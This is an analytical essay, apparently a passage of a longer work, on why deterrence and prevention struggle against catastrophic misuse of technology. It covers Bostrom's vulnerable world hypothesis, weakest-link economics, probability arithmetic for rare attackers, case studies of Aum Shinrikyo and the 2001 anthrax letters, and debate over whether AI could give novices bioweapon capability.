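# When one person is enough: why deterrence and prevention struggle against catastrophic misuse of technology

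## The argument: why one exception can be enough

Catastrophic misuse of technology is the deliberate use of tools, materials or knowledge to do harm on the scale of a city, a country or the world. Ordinary crime policy does not try to stop every offender. Police and courts catch and punish many of them, the threat of punishment deters many more people, and society absorbs the remaining harm. This works because a single murderer or arsonist can do only limited harm. If a technology let one person kill millions, this approach would fail, and safety would seem to require universal restraint, meaning that everyone able to cause the catastrophe either refrains or is stopped in time.

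### Easy nukes

The best-known treatment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who on 12 September 1933 read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. Later research showed that a bomb takes kilograms of either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that making either one is hard and costs a great deal. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

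Szilard's first thought would be to keep the discovery secret, which would mean persuading other physicists not to publish. If he gave no reason, few of them would listen, and if he explained, he would be telling more people how to make a bomb. (The real Szilard did ask colleagues to hold back their work on fission. Some agreed, and others refused because they wanted their papers in print or thought openness in science was sacred.) Physics would also keep advancing, and after some years any inventive science student could work out how to make the bomb.

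Suppose the American government agrees to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. It has to close university departments without telling anyone why. Expelled students and professors try to guess the reason, and some guess correctly. One of them tells a friend in order to show off. Another publishes because he thinks the ban is wrong, which is roughly what the American magazine *The Progressive* did in the late 1970s, when it printed secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Bostrom argues more generally that when many people can each take a step on their own, the chance that at least one of them will take it approaches one as their number grows, even if they all mean well. A scientist in another country might also make the discovery without any leak.

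The remaining option is to confiscate the materials, but no civilization can run without metal. A government could ban glassmaking and seize window panes, but shards would lie around for decades, and some people would hide their batteries before the police came. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grudge, and a few people curious about the result would be blowing up cities. Bostrom's optimistic ending has abandoned cities, no electricity, police raids on private homes, paid informers, and execution on the spot for owning banned materials. In his pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. The knowledge survives, so the danger returns when people learn to make sheet glass again.

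In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom grants that treaties helped, but they relied on the material for a bomb being hard to make, and he attributes that difficulty to luck.

### The hypothesis and its premises

From this Bostrom draws the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the present state of affairs, and he gives it three features:

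- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for finding and stopping an offender before the act. They can't make it virtually impossible for a person or a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states think their vital security is at stake.
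- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Most care to a large degree about money, status, comfort and so on, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu together, though well short of extinction. He sets the threshold there because he thinks losses of that size would already justify drastic measures.

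The hypothesis covers several kinds of danger, including arms races in which striking first pays and pollution that billions of people each add to slightly. In those cases normal people with normal motives do the damage, so changing the incentives could help a great deal. Easy nukes are different, since only a person with very unusual values would destroy a city at great cost to himself. The argument for that kind of danger goes like this:

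1. Some technology will let one person, or a small group, cause a catastrophe.
2. Many people will have the means, in the sense that they could carry the act through from start to finish.
3. In any large population a few people would do it, and some of them do not care what happens to them afterwards.
4. No control now in force reliably stops every one of them.
5. So, given enough people and enough time, somebody succeeds.

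The premise about technology is the most disputed. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom on his blog Overcoming Bias, in a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He says many people in the technology world claim it is getting easier for individuals to do great damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but he has yet to see anyone show a data series with such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapon lethality and found a steep historical rise up to the hydrogen bomb, but no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. The assault rifle and the nuclear weapon came out about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

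This is a good objection to the claim that individual destructive power has risen steadily and will keep rising. It is weaker against Bostrom, because easy nukes would arrive as a sudden jump that nobody could have predicted from the flat trend before it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks Leahy's doubt was natural. To anyone who does not know a good deal of recent physics, it sounds absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city when brought together fast enough.

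Nielsen also argues that a simple route to ruin could exist even though no one and nothing has hit on it yet, because nature and chance search very slowly through an enormous number of possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He adds that whether such "recipes for ruin" exist depends on more than the laws of physics. A germ that could cause a pandemic in one population may do little in another whose immune systems can deal with it, so people have some influence over whether a recipe exists.

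None of this shows that the premise is true. Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that even with governments as weak as they are, it is extremely unlikely that any technology makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable. Nielsen treats this view and Bostrom's as ends of a range. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems about right, so everything after the first premise is conditional on it. Hanson's second worry, that extreme cases make bad law, matters more for policy. If unlikely disasters count in favour of stronger government, then unlikely disasters caused by stronger government must count against it, and it is very hard to weigh one against the other.

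Bostrom bases the premise about motives on human variety. There is some small chance that any randomly chosen person would cause a catastrophe out of hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or plain curiosity, and that chance rises once someone has done it and the news has spread. He says malicious hackers already show much the same mix of motives (some have cut off a city's services for ransom), though he concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer. He adds that al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

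The argument has a gap, because the second and third premises could both be true while hardly anyone belongs to both groups. People who would like to destroy a city may mostly lack the skill and patience for it, and people with the skill may mostly have lives they want to keep. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since he says that what counts is how far the apocalyptic residual overlaps with the people the technology empowers. If a technology requires little more than glass and a battery, almost everyone who wants to destroy a city has the means. The harder the technology, the more the argument depends on the size of the overlap, which nobody has measured well.

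### A city or everything

How easy a destructive act must be to threaten civilization depends on how much damage one act does. Someone who can build a hydrogen bomb at home can't end civilization with it. He would need to build hundreds and get them into hundreds of cities without getting caught. Easy nukes threaten civilization only because hundreds of people would each destroy a city without coordinating.

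Bostrom then considers a harder task, in which five semi-skilled people need a whole year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and he doubts that this would threaten civilization. If the same effort instead produced a biological agent that could kill billions after release at a single point, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one such group would have to succeed. A technology can therefore be dangerous in his sense if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy.

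The value of partial success depends on how much damage each attacker can do. If each can destroy one city, stopping half of them saves half the cities. But if any one of them can destroy everything, stopping half may save nothing, so the demand for universal restraint is much stronger. Discussions of "catastrophic misuse" often conflate these two cases.

### The weakest link

Economists call it a weakest-link problem when the least careful participant sets the level of safety for everyone. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to compare this with two other cases, following a distinction that the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in 1983. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, so one lazy builder makes little difference. In the weakest-link case, each builder looks after his own stretch and the enemy climbs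 over at the lowest point, so only the laziest builder matters. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and the enemy has to get over the highest, so one good builder is enough.

Hirshleifer's results for the weakest link were fairly hopeful. In the total-effort case, people shirk because others will make up for them, and the shortfall grows as the group grows. In the weakest-link case, nobody can make up for a shirker, so there is much less to gain by shirking. Varian shows that if the participants are all alike, they will choose the level of care that is best for the group, however many of them there are. If they differ, the result depends on the person who gains least from care relative to the effort it takes. The more people a varied group includes, the less careful its least careful member is likely to be, so the system becomes less reliable as it grows. Adding people therefore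 makes the system less reliable only when they differ, which is why Bostrom's argument depends so heavily on his third condition, the wide range of motives.

The standard real example is disease eradication, which Scott Barrett models in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003). A country eliminates a disease once the immune share of its population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one sick person would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the share is about 83 per cent. The world eradicates the disease only when every country reaches that share, so success depends on the country that does least. As the other countries succeed, the last one faces less risk of importing the disease and has less reason of its own to pay for vaccination. Barrett concludes that agreeing on the goal is sometimes not enough, and somebody has to enforce the agreement.

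The eradication of smallpox shows that this can work, but it nearly failed. Barrett puts the benefits at about 90 times the costs, yet the World Health Organization's members approved the first budget by a margin of only two votes, and during the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. There was no world government to make them give more. As Barrett wrote later, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), arrangements between states have to be self-enforcing. Collapsed states are a special difficulty, and Jonathan Anomaly notes in *Why Cooperate?* (2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, that this gives every country some reason to help the others become stable.

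Catastrophic misuse looks harder to prevent than smallpox was to eradicate, for two reasons. First, a country that is slow to vaccinate still wants the disease gone, so others can pay for its vaccines or send doctors, whereas a person who wants a catastrophe will not accept help in preventing it. Second, eradication requires every country's government to comply, a couple of hundred in all, but about one person in six within each country can skip the polio vaccine without preventing eradication. Where one person can destroy everything, every person has to comply.

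Countries still matter, because people live in them and can move between them. Bostrom says that if one malicious use of a biotechnology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the machinery to prevent it. He adds in a note that the rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens are not coordinated globally, so a bad actor could look for a country with laxer rules.

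The security expert Bruce Schneier made much the same argument in *When Technology Overtakes Security* in March 2013, six years before Bostrom's paper. Most security, he says, works after the fact. Society lets people own baseball bats and arrests those who use them in a riot, which is fine as long as society can tolerate the occasional riot. When it can't, it tries to prevent the harm, either through general surveillance or by keeping particular technologies out of people's hands. Schneier thinks these measures stop amateurs better than professionals, and that no security is perfect. As it gets easier for one member of a group to destroy the whole group, and as the group grows, he argues, the odds that someone does it approach certainty. Since the whole world is now connected, everyone has to worry about "the weakest-controlled member of the weakest-controlled country".

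He worries about what a hobbyist will be able to do later, but he isn't alarmist about the present. In the same essay he calls it ridiculous to treat terrorism as an existential threat in a country where more people die in car crashes each month than died in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The arithmetic

Schneier's "approaches certainty" can be made exact. Suppose that N people have the means, and that each of them has the same small probability p, in any one year, of trying and succeeding. The chance that a given person does nothing in a given year is 1 − p. If people act independently of one another, the chance that nobody does anything for y years is 1 − p multiplied by itself N × y times. So:

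**chance of at least one attack in y years = 1 − (1 − p)^(Ny)**

Suppose a million people have the means to carry out an attack, and each has a probability p of one in a million of doing so in a given year. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The chance of at least one attack is 63 per cent in the first year and 99.995 per cent over ten years. If a policy cuts p in half, which would be a major success against an ordinary crime, the one-year risk falls to 39 per cent, but the ten-year risk falls only to 99.3 per cent. Getting the ten-year risk down to about 1 per cent would require preventing about 99.9 per cent of the attacks.

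The risk depends on the product N × p × y, which is the expected number of attacks over the period. In the example, this number is one for a single year and ten for a decade. The table shows the risk for different values of the product, before and after a policy that halves p.

| Expected attacks in the period | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving p | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
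| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | about 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | under 1% |

The top rows show where the argument stops applying. When the expected number of attacks is far below one, the chance of an attack is almost equal to that number, so halving p roughly halves the risk. If only a thousand people had the means, with p still at one in a million, the ten-year risk would be about 1 per cent, and a policy that halved p would reduce it to 0.5 per cent. Imperfect measures are therefore very useful against catastrophic misuse until many attempts are expected, when they become close to useless.

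Bostrom argues that when a dangerous technique is new, perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory can use it, so closer screening of the people who work there could noticeably reduce the risk for some years. N is still small at that stage, but it tends to grow as techniques get easier, and y grows whatever anyone does. A risk of 1 per cent a decade comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

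The formula also assumes that everybody has the same p. This is false but does little harm, since with small probabilities the result depends almost entirely on their sum. The assumption that people act independently matters more, because a famous attack might inspire imitators or frighten governments into acting. And nobody knows p. Suppose it is equally likely to be one in a million or practically zero. Then the ten-year risk in the example is about 50 per cent, which is terrible, but a larger N would not make it a certainty. The conclusion that somebody will do it sooner or later is only as certain as the claim that p isn't negligible for the people who have the means.

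The formula gives the chance of at least one attack, which is the right measure if one attack ends everything. If each attack destroys one city, a policy that halves p in the ten-year example saves five of the ten cities that would otherwise be lost on average, even though it hardly changes the chance of at least one attack.

Bostrom's own estimate is for a case between these two, where civilization falls once enough attackers have succeeded, but nobody knows in advance how many are enough. He says that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He states the assumption behind this figure but not the arithmetic. Suppose a new technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. Bostrom thinks it may be roughly as likely that the true figure is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.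 In a world of eight billion people, devastation by his definition means 1.2 billion deaths. That takes 1,200 attackers at a million deaths each, 120 at ten million, 12 at a hundred million, two at a billion, and one if a single attacker can kill everybody. The number of attackers needed therefore ranges over about three orders of magnitude (powers of ten), with the probability spread roughly evenly across them.

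If there would be 1,000 attackers and a policy cuts them to 500, it saves civilization only if the number needed to destroy it lies between 500 and 1,000. If fewer are needed, the remaining 500 are enough, and if more are needed, 1,000 would have failed anyway. Halving the number of attackers covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty about the number needed spans three orders of magnitude, the policy removes about 10 per cent of the risk (0.30 / 3). If it spans six, the policy removes 5 per cent. These two figures give Bostrom's range.

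The estimate depends heavily on how many attackers there would have been. Halving their number removes 30 per cent of the risk if there would have been only ten, because all the numbers that matter then lie within a single order of magnitude, between one and ten. It removes none of the risk if there would have been 8,000, because 4,000 is still more than any technology on the list requires. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If so, 5 to 10 per cent is too high for a technology that everybody could use.

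### Ways to respond

The possible responses differ in which part of this arithmetic they change.

Deterrence aims to lower p. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act. For sufficiently destructive technologies, Bostrom thinks this would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator, because the penalty would not stop people in the residual. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, which might discourage someone who is willing to die but not for nothing. Most of the evidence on both concerns real attackers, chiefly Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters.

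Access control limits who can obtain a material, tool, service or piece of knowledge, which keeps N down. Bostrom thinks it works well where the attacker needs something scarce but is hopeless where the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. Controls on nuclear material benefit from its scarcity. Sellers of made-to-order DNA are also trying to control access, but there are many suppliers in many countries.

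A technical restriction is a limit built into a product to stop it from doing something harmful, whoever is using it. AI developers build such limits into their models, but the limits are less effective if people can get copies without them. Developers can also hold back a dangerous ability for a while so that defenders can use it first, as some have done with AI systems that are good at hacking.

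Two other responses are more drastic. One is relinquishment, deciding not to develop a technology at all, which some scientists have urged for mirror bacteria. The other is constant preventive policing of everyone. Bostrom thinks only something close to this could deal with easy nukes in general.

Resilience is the ability to limit the harm from a successful attack, without changing N or p. Schneier calls it the best answer available, and points out that the United States survived Hurricane Katrina's destruction of New Orleans. He also doubts that it can do more than delay the problem, since attackers' technology will keep improving too. Whether he is right depends on the kind of attack, and defenders have the most options against pandemics.

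## Aum Shinrikyo: how many people both could and would

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), by John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, is one of the few attempts to put real numbers into the formula. Sotos wanted to know how long technical civilizations last, since short lifetimes might explain why astronomers have found no sign of any but ours. In his model, a civilization ends the first time anyone with the means to end it acts. To estimate how many people might have the means, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 papers with 1.56 million author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. He reasoned that if someone discovered a genetic technique that could end civilization, these are roughly the people who might be able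 to use it.

He had no data on p, the yearly chance that any one of them acts, so he tried a range of values. Setting the chance of survival at one half and solving for the number of years gives:

**median survival time ≈ 0.7 / (N × p)**

The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. With 180,000 people and p at one in ten million a year, there is an even chance that civilization ends within about 39 years. If p is one in a billion, that period is about 3,900 years. Nothing in PubMed helps to choose between the two rates. The chance of the end reaches 1 per cent much sooner, in under seven months at the higher rate and 56 years at the lower one.

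These figures assume that N, the number of people with the means, stays constant. Sotos gives a correction for steady growth, which matters most when the median is long. If N grows by 1 per cent a year, the median of 3,900 years falls to about 370, by which time some 7 million people would have the means.

### Can 180,000 people really do it?

Sotos defines N strictly. A person counts only if he can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it on the scale needed to end civilization. By that definition he puts today's figure at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Five genetics papers are poor evidence of such an ability. An author may be a statistician, or a professor who has not done laboratory work for years. On the other hand, the count leaves out technicians and company scientists who rarely publish. Sotos accepts that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer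 organisms today, and he treats the figure as a pool from which a new discovery could draw. (He also calls it a maximum, because some authors publish under more than one name. But that could equally split one productive author into two people with fewer than five papers each.)

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI sought a more direct estimate by asking two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 life scientists and doctoral students at universities. He removed those without the right skills or equipment, and then those who could not work out the method for themselves. That left 6,000 to 10,000 people, or 9,000 to 30,000 with private companies included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and ended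 with 40 to 70. He thought very few people had the know-how for one difficult step, and only one in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days the work would take. They disagreed mainly about how hard that step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working in the laboratory at night.

The table puts their figures into Sotos's formula.

| Estimate | People with the means | Median time if p is one in ten million a year | Median time if p is one in a billion a year |
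|---|---|---|---|
| Sotos, authors worldwide | 180,000 | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| Sharkey, Americans | 9,000 to 30,000 | 230 to 770 years | 23,000 to 77,000 years |
| Montague, Americans | 40 to 70 | 100,000 to 170,000 years | 10 to 17 million years |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Sharkey and Montague counted only Americans, and they considered the misuse of viruses that already exist, which might kill many people without ending civilization. But both answered the same question about the same country, and their answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even though N is supposed to be the easier of the two numbers to estimate.

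### Uncertainty about p

Sotos remarks that his figures are a best case, because survival times will be shorter than his model gives if p varies around some average. This is right where p varies between people. Suppose two people each have a 10 per cent chance of acting. The chance that neither acts is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other has none, the average is the same but the chance that neither acts is 80 per cent. The difference is small unless somebody's p is very high.

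Uncertainty about the rate for everybody has the opposite effect. Suppose the total yearly risk, N × p, is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Civilization's chance of surviving 50 years is about 0.5 per cent at the higher rate and 99.5 per cent at the lower one, so the overall chance is about 50 per cent. Averaging the two rates first, to get a yearly risk of about 5 per cent, would give a survival chance of 8 per cent, which is far too low. Fifty years without a catastrophe would also cut the probability that the true rate is 10 per cent from one half to about one in 200. But those years count as evidence only if people had the means to cause a catastrophe throughout.

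The same point weakens Sotos's conclusion about the galaxy. With a million people able to act and p at one in a billion, he calculates that only one civilization in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years, few enough to explain why we have found none. The calculation assumes that every civilization has the same N and p. If they differ, the safest ones would last much longer.

His model also assumes that people act independently and that everyone who tries succeeds. The best test of both assumptions is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried for years.

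### What Aum Shinrikyo tried to do

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) based *Aum Shinrikyo* mainly on interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders. Some of these leaders were on death row, according to Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned the leaders in detail about the biological programme before. The Japanese authorities had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

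Chizuo Matsumoto, a half-blind acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara, started Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

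The violence also escalated in steps. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the group, members killed him. They then murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes, and the defeat seems to have turned Asahara towards mass murder.

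Asahara had money and followers with scientific training. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Some of the group's other projects were fantasies. Members went to Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine among Nikola Tesla's papers, and the group bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons. Its biological attacks in 1990 and 1993 targeted American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, among other places, but as far as anyone knows they harmed nobody. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

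Aum succeeded in making the nerve agent sarin. In 1995 it released some on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. If the group had carried out its original plan, the toll could have been in the hundreds or even thousands.

### Why Aum's biological programme failed

Much of the trouble came from Aum's secrecy and its members' deference to Asahara. Only about a dozen people in his inner circle carried out the attacks, and Danzig and colleagues found that secrecy cut them off from skills they needed. The head of biology had the degrees but lacked practical experience of the work he was running. Asahara's authority secured money for the programmes but also distorted them. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), senior members exaggerated their progress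 to please him. They also moved on to large-scale production without any evidence that the earlier steps had worked.

The police could have done more. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building complained about a foul smell, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The police did hold Aum back once, unintentionally, in 1990. After they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

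Sotos's assumption that every attempt succeeds is wrong for a group like Aum. The p in his formula should be the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. If one attempt in a hundred works, a median of 39 years becomes 3,900 years. But a low success rate is only limited comfort, because Aum kept trying after it failed. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but the player keeps pulling the trigger. Bleek thinks Aum failed as much because it bungled the work as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might be more competent.

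The assumption of independence fails too. A dozen people acting on one man's orders are effectively one potential attacker with the labor of a dozen. Sotos allows for this by counting groups as well as individuals. Aum also combined the intent to cause a catastrophe with the necessary scientific training, which one person rarely has together. Asahara wanted the catastrophe but lacked the training, while the scientists who had it had joined a religious movement, not a plot to cause one. By the time he ordered the attacks, many of the inner circle had already taken part in crimes, which made it hard for them to leave.

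In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, since experience can push somebody into it. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies are a major cause. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is a suggestion more than a finding. Still, Aum fits his general point well. Hardly anyone who took up yoga in Tokyo in 1985 would have been on such a list, but p for some of them rose a great deal over the next ten years.

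### People who want everyone dead

Aum did not want to exterminate humanity, as David Thorstad (2023) shows in *Epistemics*. He relies on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's book about Aum, which describes how Asahara expected to survive Armageddon with a small band of followers and build a new religious world. Aum's doctors planned to rebuild medicine afterwards. Yet writers often cite Aum as proof that some groups want to exterminate humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that it sought "the destruction of humanity", and the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made much the same claim.

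Thorstad gives two reasons why this matters. First, survivors might recover from a disaster that kills nearly everyone, but extinction is permanent. Second, killing everybody outside a group is much harder than killing everybody, because most things that would protect the group would protect other people too. He is right, and anyone estimating the risk of extinction should stop using Aum as an example of the motive. The correction matters less for the vulnerable world hypothesis, because Aum's leader hoped for far more deaths than Bostrom's definition of devastation requires.

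Guy Edward Bartkus is a better example of somebody who thought humanity should not exist. On 17 May 2025 Bartkus, who was 25, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion destroyed the clinic, killed him and injured four other people, according to *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (Hernandez, 2025). The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes him as a "pro-mortalist" who believed that people should not be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

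Prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with sending Bartkus materials for explosives and said that Park shared his views. Park died in custody a few weeks after his arrest, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, so no jury heard the case against him. Records showed that Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research explosives.

A person can believe that it is best not to exist and still be unwilling to kill everybody, and Bartkus left no proof of what he would have done with a more powerful weapon. But the bombing is strong evidence that some people hold such views strongly enough to kill and die for them. It also shows how little such a person can do with ordinary means, since Bartkus killed only himself.

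### Would AI bring malice and skill together?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that these limits may not last. In his view, the motive for mass killing and the ability to carry it out may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. A sufficiently capable AI model could give him the expert's ability by guiding him through the whole process over weeks or months and correcting his mistakes.

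Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would try to cause a catastrophe despite any deterrent, the low end of what Bostrom finds plausible, and that the 180,000 people on Sotos's list are typical of humanity. The expected number who both could and would is then 0.18, or about a one in six chance of at least one. If the experts are ten times less likely than other people to want a catastrophe, as Amodei's account suggests they might be, the expected number drops to 0.018. Now suppose AI gives the means to a billion ordinary people. The expected number becomes 1,000. The number of people who could cause a catastrophe has grown about 5,600 times, but the expected number who both could and would has grown about 56,000 times, because the new people lack the careers and temperaments that made the experts less likely to want one.

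Amodei also says that, by Anthropic's measurements, AI models may have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas by mid-2025. In the formula, doubling each attacker's chance only halves the median time. Growth in N matters far more, and it depends on how much AI helps novices, which researchers have started to test in trials.

Many biosecurity practitioners think this puts too much weight on ability. Olvera reports that they consider biological weapons bad for almost any purpose, because the attacker can't control when a disease spreads or whom it infects, and protecting his own side would give the plan away. For nearly everything violent people want to achieve, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so it may not change which weapon they choose. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term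 risks, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people are busy and don't want to commit any.

Amodei considers a version of this the best objection to his argument. An attacker might infect himself, a plague doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men, and most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work. He replies that this is flimsy protection. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 were patient, and anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible has a reason to choose biology. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as AI makes one widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of one across millions of people and a few years.

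The practitioners' argument works well for attackers with a political aim or a grudge against particular people, but much less well for Amodei's last type, who wants the highest possible death toll and has no side to protect. The dispute therefore depends on how many people of that type exist, and the record of past attacks provides surprisingly little evidence about that.

### How much the quiet record shows

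Experts have overestimated this danger before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that within five or ten years terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those deadlines passed long ago. Olvera counts only one fatal biological attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

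Skill has meanwhile become more common. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, as Transformer points out. At that rate, about 250,000 people have earned one since 2001, and together they have had that training for roughly 3 million person-years. Suppose all of them had the means and none has carried out a fatal attack. If p were one in a million a year, we would expect three attacks, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. So the record gives fairly strong evidence that p is below one in a million.

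Both rates in the table are already below that. If p is one in ten million, the chance of no attack in 3 million person-years is about 74 per cent. If it is one in a billion, the chance is 99.7 per cent. We should expect no attack either way, so the absence of one barely helps us choose between a median of 39 years and one of 3,900. If only a few of these people had the means, we can learn even less from the record.

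This makes precise estimates of extinction risk hard to defend. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 1 in 30. Spread evenly over 80 years, that is a yearly risk of about 0.04 per cent and a median wait of about 1,600 years, which falls between the two figures for Sotos's 180,000 people. In another post from 2023, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad finds very little support for the number in Ord's reasons. Ord says that as biotechnology spreads, the people with access to it are more likely to include someone with malign intent. Thorstad replies that this concerns motive, and that Ord needs to show these people will be able to cause an existential catastrophe. The Soviet Union had 9,000 scientists working on biological weapons, and by one expert's account they never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

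This is a fair criticism of the estimate. A growing N matters only if the technology can do what the argument requires, and having more biologists does not show that it can. One reader answered that Ord's figure covers the whole period to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is now. Nobody could have evidence of that yet, which explains why Ord lacks direct evidence but doesn't make 1 in 30 a better estimate than 1 in 3,000.

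The record of past attacks may also leave out the people who matter most. Someone might think the world would be better without humans, perhaps for the sake of animals or to end all suffering. Killing five people, or five thousand, would cause suffering without bringing him any closer to his goal. He would have no reason to act until he could kill everyone, and until then he would look like anybody else. If such people exist, a technology that could end humanity would make them potential attackers for the first time, and the small death tolls of past attacks would be a poor guide to the risk. Some of these people might also be careful and highly skilled, unlike the disturbed loner in Amodei's argument.

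The Palm Springs attack is some evidence against this, because Bartkus held roughly this kind of view and attacked a single clinic with a car bomb instead of waiting. But people who do wait would leave no trace, so his case can't show how common they are, and the fact that we haven't seen any isn't evidence either way about whether they exist.

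## The 2001 anthrax letters: what punishment and vetting can do

The standard theory of deterrence is an economic one, which Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of his article of 1968. He treats a would-be offender as somebody deciding whether to take a gamble. According to the account of the model on FindLaw, a legal reference site, he commits the offence if its expected utility is positive, meaning that the gain is worth the risk of the penalty. In the simplest version he keeps the gain even when the police catch him, and punishment deters him if:

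**chance of punishment × severity of punishment > gain from the offence**

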